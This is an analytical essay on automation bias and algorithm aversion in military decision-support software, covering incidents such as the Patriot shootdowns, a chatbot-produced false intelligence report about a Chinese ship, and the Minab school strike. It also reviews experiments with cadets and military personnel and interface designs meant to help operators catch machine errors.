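Ding offers a rival explanation, tracing the errors to how the US military buys software, years before any crew goes on duty. It has usually used the waterfall method. Officials fix the requirements, contractors design and build the system, and operators try it only near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Jaffe recalled that when RCA sent the Navy its requirements for Aegis, the Navy responded with one meeting of a few hours. Hawley remembered testing an early Patriot interface so prone to error that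 an insect landing on it could change the settings, but the Army fielded it anyway, having already spent the money.

Ding adds two cases. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker after its crew became confused about which station controlled the steering and engines, and ten sailors died. The ship had touch-screen controls, and crews the Navy later surveyed overwhelmingly preferred mechanical ones. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, by contrast, the Air Force scheduled flights with software that developers had built in short cycles with its users. When the growing number of flights overloaded the program, the developers fixed it within 12 hours.

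These cases make Ding's account plausible but do not isolate the effect of waterfall development. If most military software of the period came from the same process, most accidents would involve that process even if it did no harm. Kabul is also only one success, and it involved a scheduling tool rather than a weapon. The best evidence for Ding's account is that people knew about some of the hazards beforehand. Operational testing had shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault.

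Nobody added that risk to operator training either, which also supports the CSET argument. An organisation can compensate for a known fault if it tells its crews, and a contractor can fix it if crews report it early enough. Accident inquiries tend to focus on the crew and overlook the contractor's role. Ding counted more than 70 references to the ship's captain in the Navy's 153-page report on the Vincennes, and none to the contractor, RCA.

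### The Chinese ship

Software can also mislead people who do not know they are relying on it. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their four sources said the military had begun preparing to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air.

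ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives the sequence that CNN reported:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot.
2. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence, and identified the cargo wrongly.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent the report out.
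4. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called off the boarding.

CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. It is also unclear what prompted the late check, which matters because a routine check would be much more reassuring than one officer's hunch.

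The chatbot was an assist design. The analyst had the manifest data and could presumably have checked the chatbot's answer against them, so the analyst's error may have been automation bias. The officers who received the report may have trusted a colleague too much, but they could not adjust their trust in the chatbot, because the document looked familiar and apparently gave no sign that a chatbot had identified the cargo.

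A warning label on the analyst's screen would therefore not have helped the people planning the boarding. They needed the report to state which conclusions came from a chatbot and what evidence supported them. But CNN found that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026).

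### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Most of those killed were children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, and other counts range from about 150 to 180.

A preliminary military investigation found that the United States was responsible, The New York Times (2026) reported in March. The basic mistake was that officers at US Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school building had once been part of the Iranian base next to it. An analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019. But according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times, the analyst recorded them in a tool not linked to the official target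 database. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used an AI system, the Maven Smart System, in the wider campaign to identify priority targets and help choose weapons for them. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but this does not show that Claude had any part in choosing this target.

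Accounts of AI's role in the strike come mostly from anonymous officials and have changed over time. In March, former military officials and others familiar with the operation told the news outlet Semafor that human error, not AI, was to blame, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026). In July, three sources told CNN that the military had received repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

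In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had attributed the US strike on an Iranian primary school partly to over-reliance on AI, as well as to flawed intelligence and outdated images. Chinese broadcaster CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) relayed the American reporting in more detail. Some Central Command staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence on potential targets. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

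According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by then.

The error was already in the database, so the available evidence can be explained without supposing that AI misread an image or invented a target. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven passed the error on, and some staff wrongly expected it to catch such errors. Those staff would have taken the absence of a warning to mean that a person or a system had checked the data. That would be close to an omission error, although whether their reliance on Maven was biased depends on what they had learned about the software from their training and commanders.

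It is not known whether Maven proposed the school as a target before any person did, how long anyone spent reviewing it, or whether staff would have looked for newer images if they had not had Maven. The American targeting process includes an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, and it is unclear whether Central Command carried it out. Even if a person approved the target, that would not show whether staff relied too heavily on Maven.

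### The dispute over Lavender

The argument about Lavender concerns how long Israeli officers spent reviewing the people it marked as suspected militants. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that officers had often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. His sources also said that the military knew the software was wrong in roughly 10 per cent of cases.

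The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also doubt the accounts that reviews lasted only seconds.

The two sides may partly be describing different things. A rule that analysts must examine a target does not show how long they took, and a 20-second approval could have followed a longer examination by someone else. The six officers also may not represent every unit or every month of the war. Public evidence does not settle the matter, which would require time-stamped records of who opened which files.

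The figures from the interviews would be damning if they were typical. At 20 seconds each, an officer could get through 180 names in an hour, of which about 18 would be wrong. Checking only whether the target was a man would catch a mistake when the software had marked a woman, but would miss every man wrongly marked as a militant, however careful the officer was. What the officers checked therefore matters at least as much as how long they took. An experiment with Israeli personnel on a replica system is a more direct way to study this than interviews after the fact.

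### The errors that operators caught

These cases show how a human check can fail, but not how often it does. Suppose two missile batteries each shoot down one friendly aircraft in a year. At the first, the software wrongly labelled 100 friendly aircraft as hostile, and the crew caught 99 of the errors. At the second, the software made two such errors, and the crew caught one. The batteries have the same accident record, even though the first crew caught 99 per cent of the software's errors and the second caught half.

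Nobody has published a count of the errors that Patriot crews caught in 2003. Ding reports that pilots feared flying in airspace that Patriot covered because its radars locked on to their aircraft so often. Crews presumably resolved most of those cases without firing. Some may have noticed a wrong label and corrected it, while others may never have come close to firing. Without records that separate the two, even a large number of harmless radar locks is weak evidence of how good the crews were.

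Somebody caught the error that nearly led to the boarding of the Chinese ship, but the public knows about it only because people talked to CNN. Most successful checks are more routine, such as when an officer asks for a newer photograph and then removes a building from a target list. If nobody records that the software had recommended the building, the correction is missing from the evidence, while a mistake that nobody catches may lead to a long inquiry.

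Accidents also reveal little about the good advice that operators reject. If a crew dismisses a correct warning about a drone and the drone turns back, no inquiry follows, but the destruction of an airliner is impossible to miss. Counting only accidents could therefore make a crew that trusts its software look worse than one that ignores it, even if the second crew makes more mistakes.

Accidents also don't show whether a person made the system better or worse overall. Patriot's software would presumably have fired on the Tornado even with nobody at the console, so that accident shows that the human check failed once, but not how useful the check was over the whole war. Measuring that would require knowing which of the machine's outputs were wrong, including the ones that caused no harm.

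## Experiments with soldiers and cadets

When experimenters insert errors into a machine's output, they know which outputs are wrong and can count how many errors people catch and miss. Most of the older experiments of this kind used students or other volunteers. Since 2022, researchers have run several on military decisions, some with serving personnel or officer cadets. Overall, the recent experiments found more distrust of machines than over-reliance on them.

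### AI knowledge and the aircraft task

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds of seven or ten seconds each, with part of the aeroplane hidden.

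In most rounds, after answering, participants received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. They read a short description of the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. The advice was right half the time, regardless of the adviser or its description.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to trust it too much, and people who know a lot to trust it about the right amount. They combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into an index of AI background. The predicted chance of switching answers after AI advice rose from 20 per cent at the bottom of the index to a peak of 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent at the top. The rise was steepest for familiarity, meaning how much people had heard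 or read about AI. On that measure alone, the chance rose from 19 to 29 per cent before falling to 22.

The curve shows how often people switched, not how biased they were. Because the advice was right at random, it contradicted the first answer about half the time, however skilled the participant was. If people switched only when the advice contradicted them, a rate of 25 per cent means that they gave way in half of the disagreements. That need not indicate bias, because the average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice.

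The fall at the top of the curve is also weaker than it looks. The published coefficients predict 16 per cent for a perfect score of 1.0, which nobody achieved, and about 19 per cent for 0.86, the highest score in the sample. Few people came near 0.86, and about three-quarters scored below 0.31.

Better support for the theory comes from how often switching helped. Among people who had done badly in practice, Horowitz and Kahn looked at cases where switching after AI advice either corrected a mistake or created one. The share of these switches that corrected a mistake rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. People with more AI background were apparently better at telling good advice from bad, which the switching rate alone can't show.

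### West Point cadets and wrong advice

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They recruited them by emailing 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course and offering a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the course's points. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

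The main analysis covers the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice against a guide. Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians did.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds in which they followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
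| Share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of the rounds with wrong advice (estimated) | about 8% | about 18% |
| Reported rate of algorithm aversion | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The paper's headline figures, 3.9 per cent for cadets and 9.0 per cent for civilians, understate how often people followed wrong advice when they got it, because they are shares of all rounds with AI advice, and the advice was wrong in only about half of those. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets doing five rounds each should have produced about 524 rounds with it, close to the 516 reported. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice roughly doubles both rates, so the civilians' rate is still a little over twice the cadets'. The paper's statistical model, which uses only these rounds, gives 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

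The aversion figures need a much larger correction. Kahn and colleagues counted participants as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it, and classed any failure to follow correct advice as aversion. A cadet whose first answer was right, and who then saw the AI agree, was therefore classed as averse for not switching. The totals must include these rounds, because rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer would account for only about half of them.

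The paper classes 229 of the cadets' 516 rounds, or 44 per cent, as aversion. About 258 rounds would have had correct advice, so this count implies that cadets rejected good advice nine times in ten. But if their first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, as in practice, about 199 of the 258 needed no correction. In the other 59 or so, cadets took the advice about 29 times and kept a wrong answer about 30 times. On that estimate, they rejected good advice in about 6 per cent of all rounds, rather than 44 per cent.

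The time limit probably made the cadets' first answers worse than in practice. If 65 per cent of those answers were right, cadets kept a wrong answer in about 61 of 90 rounds. They therefore rejected between half and two-thirds of the advice that could have helped them, which is still a good deal of aversion. But they were selective, giving way in a third to a half of cases where the advice was right and their answer wrong, and in only 10 to 12 per cent of cases where the reverse was true.

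By the same arithmetic, civilians switched to correct advice in only about 78 rounds but to wrong advice in 143. People who are close to guessing should switch to both about equally often, so the civilian counts are harder to explain and should be read with some caution.

### What made the cadets different

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets better calibrated. The cadets did score higher on the AI background index, at 0.41 against 0.25. But in a statistical model that controlled for West Point attendance, neither AI background, trust in AI nor practice score made a detectable difference to how often people followed wrong advice. The cadets followed wrong advice less often for some reason that the measures of AI knowledge apparently did not capture.

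The difference between the cadets and the civilians has several other possible explanations. The cadets were better at the task, and five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. They may also have tried harder because their course director had recruited them. Finally, they took the test three years after the civilians, and by then many people had seen ChatGPT give wrong answers confidently.

The cadets paid more attention to the description of the adviser. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested. (The cadets' overall switching rate is about twice as high in the paper's tables as in its text, so the ratio is more reliable than the figures themselves.) This would be a sensible habit in the field, but it didn't help the cadets in the experiment, because the well-tested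 adviser was wrong just as often. The same habit would make a cadet vulnerable to badly tested software with a false safety record.

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the experiment's findings, since no participant received training between tests. Horowitz told the outlet that the result suggests such training could be effective, but that the cadets' preparation is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

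### A replica of a targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested how a detailed replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting affected the decisions of 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. This task was closer to approving a real strike than identifying an aeroplane from a picture is. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike was likely to cause a lot of collateral damage.

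Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants in this study were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from software. Giving them more detailed information removed the gap. Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

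This comparison measures which source people prefer, not how much weight they should have given either one. Suppose officers approve 80 of 100 badly founded strikes when a human analyst recommends them and 70 when software does. By this test they would be averse to the software, but they would still have approved 70 strikes that they should have stopped. The result is good evidence against the idea that military personnel trust a recommendation more because a computer made it, but much weaker evidence that they would catch the computer's mistakes.

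The second finding has the same problem. If explanations raised approval of well-founded strikes, they improved the decisions, but if they raised approval of all strikes, they replaced one error with another. According to the abstract, the explanations promoted "more thoughtful evaluations", which would be encouraging if those evaluations were also more accurate.

Some of the variation may come from differences between people rather than from the software. According to a reader's summary beneath Schneier's post, men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If so, approval rates from one sample may be a poor guide to those of another unit, or of the same unit when its members feel more vengeful after a massacre.

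Aversion to individual recommendations also does little to limit the total number of strikes. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 in a day. If officers approved 80 per cent of the human-led process's targets and only 60 per cent of the AI system's, strikes would rise from 80 a year to 30 a day.

### Labels on a gunner's screen

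*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment from August and September 2024 in which 81 trainee officers from the Australian Defence Force Academy played the role of a remote gunner. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger came near friendly troops. Participants moved a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to shoot. Their orders required them to identify hostile intent before shooting, so the right decision was to shoot at an armed threat and hold fire at someone with a camera or a phone.

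Some clips had no labels, while others had correct or incorrect boxes and captions like those from object-recognition software. The labels did not have a statistically significant effect on how often participants decided correctly. What the stranger was carrying made a large difference in some of the clips. The table shows the approximate share of correct decisions, converted from the study's estimates and averaged over the other features of the clips.

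| Object the stranger carried | Higher-resolution video | Lower-resolution video |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle (first set of clips) | 93% | 82% |
| Camera (first set) | 29% | 14% |
| Gun (second set) | 96% | 98% |
| Phone (second set) | 94% | 87% |

Dobos and colleagues estimate that most participants shot the person in the camera clips, who was not a threat. This implies that the right decision in those clips was not obvious, although they describe the right decision in their scenarios as fairly obvious. A correct label could have prevented many of these mistakes, but apparently did not. In the sharper video, even an effect at the top of the confidence interval for correct labels would have raised accuracy on the camera clips only from about 29 to just under 40 per cent, assuming labels helped equally with rifles and cameras. The other estimates are less precise, and an experiment with 81 people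 could easily have missed a modest effect.

Wrong labels did no detectable harm because participants paid little attention to any labels. They ignored correct labels even in clips they could not judge reliably by eye. This algorithm aversion, or at least neglect, would kill people in the field.

Participants may have disregarded the labels altogether because the experimenters had told them the labels could be inaccurate. Dobos and colleagues also suggest that people prefer what they see for themselves to second-hand information. That preference protects a gunner looking straight at the target much more than an officer at headquarters who sees only the images the software has selected.

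### What senior officers say they trust

The last of these studies, *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), asked officers about their trust instead of observing their decisions. In October 2023, it surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare people for senior command. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a large war against a peer adversary, and rated their trust in it from strong distrust to strong trust. Nine features varied at random across the descriptions, including the system's precision, how much control humans kept, how many civilians it killed and how many soldiers it saved. This method, called a conjoint experiment, measures how much each feature changes the rating when the others vary too.

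On a scale from 0 to 1, the officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust was also somewhat lower under manual control, so more human control did not always raise it. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust falling to 0.47 for the systems that killed the most civilians. International regulation raised trust, but an adversary's adoption of the same system made no clear difference.

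*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) describes service members as questioning the merits of teaming with machines, but their ratings look milder than that. Average trust stayed above the scale's midpoint of 0.5 even for the fully autonomous systems, and dropped below it only for the deadliest ones. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, "no matter how good it is", but also called it a big part of the future.

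Lushenko argues that the findings contradict claims that service members uncritically defer to machines. The findings show that officers have discriminating opinions, which is useful for anyone deciding what to buy, but people can hold such opinions and still defer in practice. The students in Skitka's cockpit experiment, for example, underrated the aid's accuracy but still followed most of its wrong instructions. The war-college officers also knew each system's precision and how many civilians it had killed. An officer at a console has to decide whether to believe one particular recommendation without having that information in advance.

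### Why the older experiments found more bias

In Skitka's older work, students followed about 65 per cent of wrong instructions, while the West Point cadets followed about 8 per cent. Military training may explain some of this gap, but civilians who did the cadets' task followed only about 18 per cent, so differences between the experiments probably explain most of it.

The biggest difference is how reliable the machine had been. Skitka's aid was usually right, and the students could see that on their instruments. The aircraft adviser was right half the time, over ten rounds at most, and participants got feedback only in the practice rounds before it appeared, so they had no chance to learn from a run of correct outputs that checking was a waste of time. The Australian cadets saw 12 short clips with a mix of correct, incorrect and missing labels, also too few to form a habit. These experiments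 show how people treat a machine they have just started using, while the gauge experiments of the 1990s showed what happens after an hour or two with one that usually works.

The timing of the advice also matters. In the aircraft task, people committed to an answer before they saw the advice, so following it meant admitting a mistake. Skitka's students often saw the instruction before they had formed a view. Most military software works the same way, with the label "hostile" already on the screen when the operator first looks at the track.

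Participants in the newer experiments also had little else to do. They looked at one aircraft, strike or video at a time, whereas the students in the older ones had to keep steering.

None of the new studies measured omission errors. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this. Their participants could not revise their answers in the rounds without advice, so the experiment could not show whether they would have taken the lack of advice as a sign that nothing was wrong. The Australian clips without labels served as a comparison and did not represent running software that had missed a weapon. Omission errors were common among Skitka's aided students, so a study that leaves out these errors can find little automation bias in people who would show a lot of it when the software raises no alerts.

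Low stakes and the presence of researchers can't explain why the newer results differ from those of the 1990s, although both are common explanations. The students in the earlier experiments were not making life-or-death decisions either, and they also knew they were being studied. A warning that the machine might be wrong can't explain the difference either, because Skitka's students were warned too. These features matter more when applying the results to operations, and they don't all have the same effect. Knowing that researchers will examine a decision probably makes people more careful, as a reader of Schneier's post suggested in contrasting the Israeli results with the reported 20-second approvals of Lavender's targets. Low stakes may make people careless, or may make them willing to overrule a machine when they would be afraid to if they had to explain the decision to an inquiry.

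The old and new findings could both be true of the same soldier. Someone may at first distrust a new targeting tool, check everything and reject some good advice, but stop checking if the tool is right for six months. None of the five studies followed anyone beyond a single sitting, so they would have recorded the early distrust and missed any later drop in checking.

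## Interface features and training that aim to reduce over-reliance

A remedy for over-reliance that improves discrimination, the ability to tell the machine's wrong outputs from its right ones, is better than one that simply makes people doubt the machine. More doubt would help a soldier who has stopped checking an old targeting tool, but it would lead a soldier who distrusts a new one to reject even more good advice.

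Suppose software recommends firing 1,000 times and is right 980 times. The table shows a baseline operator, who catches 40 per cent of the software's errors and blocks 3 per cent of its correct recommendations, and two changes from that baseline.

| Operator | Wrong shots stopped, of 20 | Justified shots blocked, of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 8 | 29 |
| Discriminates better | 12 | 29 |
| Is more suspicious | 12 | 98 |

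Researchers who count only how often people follow wrong advice would see the same improvement in both cases, although the suspicious operator now blocks more than three times as many justified shots.

### Displayed reliability and confidence

A combat-identification aid on a rifle sends a query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers. If nothing answers, the aid shows "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, had 24 people use a simulated aid whose reliability varied, and told half of them how reliable it was. They measured response bias, meaning how willing a person is to call a target hostile, whatever it is. People should be more willing to do this when "unknown" nearly always means an enemy. Those who were told the aid's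 reliability adjusted their response bias more appropriately than those who weren't.

A reliability figure can improve soldiers' decisions on average by showing how much to rely on the aid, but it doesn't help them tell which "unknowns" are friends. The right figure also depends on who is nearby. Suppose one transponder in ten is broken and there are no civilians present. With 50 friends and 50 enemies, the aid will show "unknown" for five friends and all 50 enemies, so 91 per cent of unknowns are enemies. With 90 friends and ten enemies, only 53 per cent of unknowns are enemies. A soldier who learned the first figure in training and then fought beside a large friendly unit would be far too ready to shoot.

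Telling operators about a machine's bias so that they will correct for it could have the opposite effect. Justin Hollands, who worked on the 2009 experiment, later described tests of an automatic target detector to a reporter for Motherboard's *Can soldiers trust guns that tell them where to shoot*. People who were told about the detector's bias became more likely to identify targets in line with it. Following the detector more closely may have been sensible, because people detected targets much better with it than without it, whatever its bias.

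In *Beyond Identity* (2011), Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson put information about the aid's reliability on the display itself, where it could change from moment to moment. They compared a pie chart with a mesh of randomly mixed colours, and tested showing reliability together with the target's identity against showing the two separately. People relied on the aid more appropriately when the two were combined. They also told targets apart better with the mesh than with the pie chart, although in a second experiment, which used still scenes, the mesh had this advantage only at lower levels of reliability.

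Where an interface shows the software's confidence affects whether operators read it. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* describes a test of two ways to display target-recognition software's confidence in each target's identity on a military map. One design printed the probabilities in a label, while the other showed a dot and revealed them only when the user hovered over it. Users had the best situational awareness with the label, though the sample was small. Labels take up space, however, and an operator with 50 tracks on the screen may not want percentages beside all of them.

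A confidence score for each output is more useful for catching errors than an overall figure. If the screen shows 99 per cent beside most tracks and 70 per cent beside a few, the operator knows which to check, whereas 98 per cent beside every track gives no reason to check one rather than another. The scores have to be accurate, because if outputs marked 70 per cent are right 95 per cent of the time, the display will cause needless overrides.

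*Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) reports tests of an interface for managing uncrewed vehicles. Showing the system's uncertainty seemed to make the interface less usable, but operators performed better and relied more on its key parts. Operators may dislike such displays, so a force that chose displays by crew preference could reject a useful one.

### The machine's reasoning

An interface can also show operators why the machine recommends something, so they have a chance to spot a false premise or a fact the machine has overlooked. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested such displays with people who commanded a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a best plan and a backup. Participants did eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, or how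 much the agent revealed about its plans. The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

Performance and trust rose with transparency, but workload and response time did not. This is an unusually good result, because extra information normally takes time to read. However, greater trust could explain some of the improvement. The agent was right in five missions out of eight, so accepting every plan would have given a score of 62.5 per cent. People who accepted its plans more often would therefore tend to score better even if they could not tell good plans from bad. The higher scores are evidence of better judgement only if people also rejected more of the wrong plans.

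Other experiments have had similar results. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) found that greater transparency need not increase workload, although also displaying uncertainty did not raise trust any further. A review by DST Group, the Australian defence department's research arm, identified five studies that varied transparency in this way. Jessie Chen of the US Army Research Laboratory co-wrote most of them, so the evidence is less independent than five studies would suggest.

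### When more detail brings complacency back

More detail can also undo the benefit. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) had 60 people guide a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city while watching for threats and answering questions from headquarters. An agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area, and a third saw both of these and the age of the report behind the reason, such as one hour.

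Each person received 18 recommendations, six of them wrong. Wright and colleagues counted accepting a wrong one as a sign of complacency and rejecting a right one as a sign of distrust or poor awareness. They also timed the decisions, because a quick wrong answer suggests complacency more than a slow one, which may be an honest mistake. This design is good for distinguishing people who can spot wrong recommendations from people who are just more suspicious of recommendations in general. One flaw is that the analysis excluded three recruits who fell asleep during their sessions, even though falling asleep is relevant to complacency.

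Showing only the reason for a recommendation reduced complacency. Adding the report's age brought complacency back, with worse performance and less appropriate trust. This is probably because people could use the reason but not the age. A commander's messages also told them whether there was activity on their current route, and they could compare that with a reason such as "dense fog". But they had no way to find out whether an hour-old report of fog was still true. With other tasks to do, the easiest way to deal with that uncertainty was to accept the recommendation.

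In a second experiment, participants could see reported threats on both the current route and the proposed one. This time, the agent's reasons had little effect on complacency, perhaps because people could judge the routes for themselves. The ambiguous detail still seemed harmful, since people who saw it decided faster and performed worse. Individual differences also had more influence than in the first experiment, so the same display may help some crew members but not others.

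At an air-defence console, the message "last identification reply 40 seconds ago" could cause the same problem. Operators would need to know whether 40 seconds is normal. If it is not, the display should mark the reply as out of date, or the software should send another query. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias*, which describes the same convoy task, also reports that the agent was wrong a third of the time. Its users therefore had frequent reminders to read the agent's reasons. An operator whose software is right 98 per cent of the time may stop reading them.

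### Explanations that help people check and explanations that persuade

An explanation that lists only the evidence for a label can make the label more convincing without making it easier to check, even when the label is wrong. Suppose a console labels an aircraft "hostile" and shows that it is fast, approaching and on a typical attack heading. All of this may also be true of an airliner. If the console instead showed the aircraft's transponder code beside the civilian flight that should be using it, an operator could quickly find the mistake.

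Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring Automation Bias in Human–AI Collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies published between 2015 and 2025. They concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Explanations that were too technical, too demanding or too simple could strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. Putting more effort into verification reduced complacency, so Romeo and Conti recommended explanations that lead people to check for themselves.

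*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit from a maze. People decided whether to check the AI partly by weighing the effort of checking against the benefit. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to verify. They did little when the maze was easy enough to check anyway, or when the explanation was hard to follow.

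Explaining why a system makes mistakes can persuade people to rely on it too much. Dzindolet and colleagues, in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), asked people to find camouflaged soldiers in photographs with the help of an imperfect detector. After seeing the detector make mistakes, people distrusted even a reliable one. Telling them why it might make mistakes restored their trust and made them rely on it more, even when that reliance was unwarranted. The explanation seems to have led people to excuse the errors they had seen rather than to be more careful.

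More detail also removed Israeli personnel's reluctance to act on software recommendations, but willingness to act is a poor measure of an explanation's quality. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Vered and colleagues in which explanations did not consistently stop people from accepting wrong suggestions and sometimes made them accept more.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

An interface can make operators commit to their own judgement before it shows them the machine's. They then have to look at the evidence at least once, and a disagreement gives them a reason to look again. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this with 199 people who looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredients to replace to cut carbohydrates. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait for it.

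Together, these three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing only the AI's advice and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs were also less helpful to people who do not enjoy effortful thinking than to those who do, although a military force presumably most needs to improve the checking of the first group.

Deciding first might also make people stubborn. The West Point cadets, who identified each aircraft before seeing any advice, seldom followed wrong advice but rejected much of the advice that could have helped them. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show whether the order was responsible. A fair trial would compare both orders and count rejections of good advice as carefully as acceptances of bad advice.

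Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 cockpit simulation in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75 per cent did so. With a traditional checklist, 25 per cent made the same mistake. One plausible explanation is that the automated checklist gave pilots an answer before they had worked through the evidence, though the two checklists also differed in other ways.

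The main drawback of having console operators decide before they see the label is the time it takes. If an unaided identification takes 15 seconds and one track arrives every minute, these identifications take up a quarter of the operator's time. Hiding the label also delays the response when the label is right, which is nearly always. The method is much better suited to a target list that officers review over several hours, and perhaps to a random sample of radar tracks, than to a missile attack.

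### Reflection prompts and counter-evidence

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two tools that slow operators down without hiding the machine's answer. A reflection machine asks the operator questions, such as why the software made this recommendation and what else could explain the data. A defeater is a signal that gives the operator a reason to doubt the output. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to distrust the data behind the output, for example by showing that a photograph is seven years old. A rebutting defeater provides evidence for a different conclusion, such as a newer photograph showing a playground.

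The defeaters seem more promising, because they can appear when something specific is wrong. A general question such as "Are you sure?" applies equally well whether the machine is right or wrong, so unless it leads operators to evidence, it can only make them more hesitant. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that reflection machines carry less risk of automation bias than ordinary decision aids because they pose questions and do not assert facts. But a question also directs attention, so a prompt about altitude may lead a busy operator to check the altitude and overlook the transponder code.

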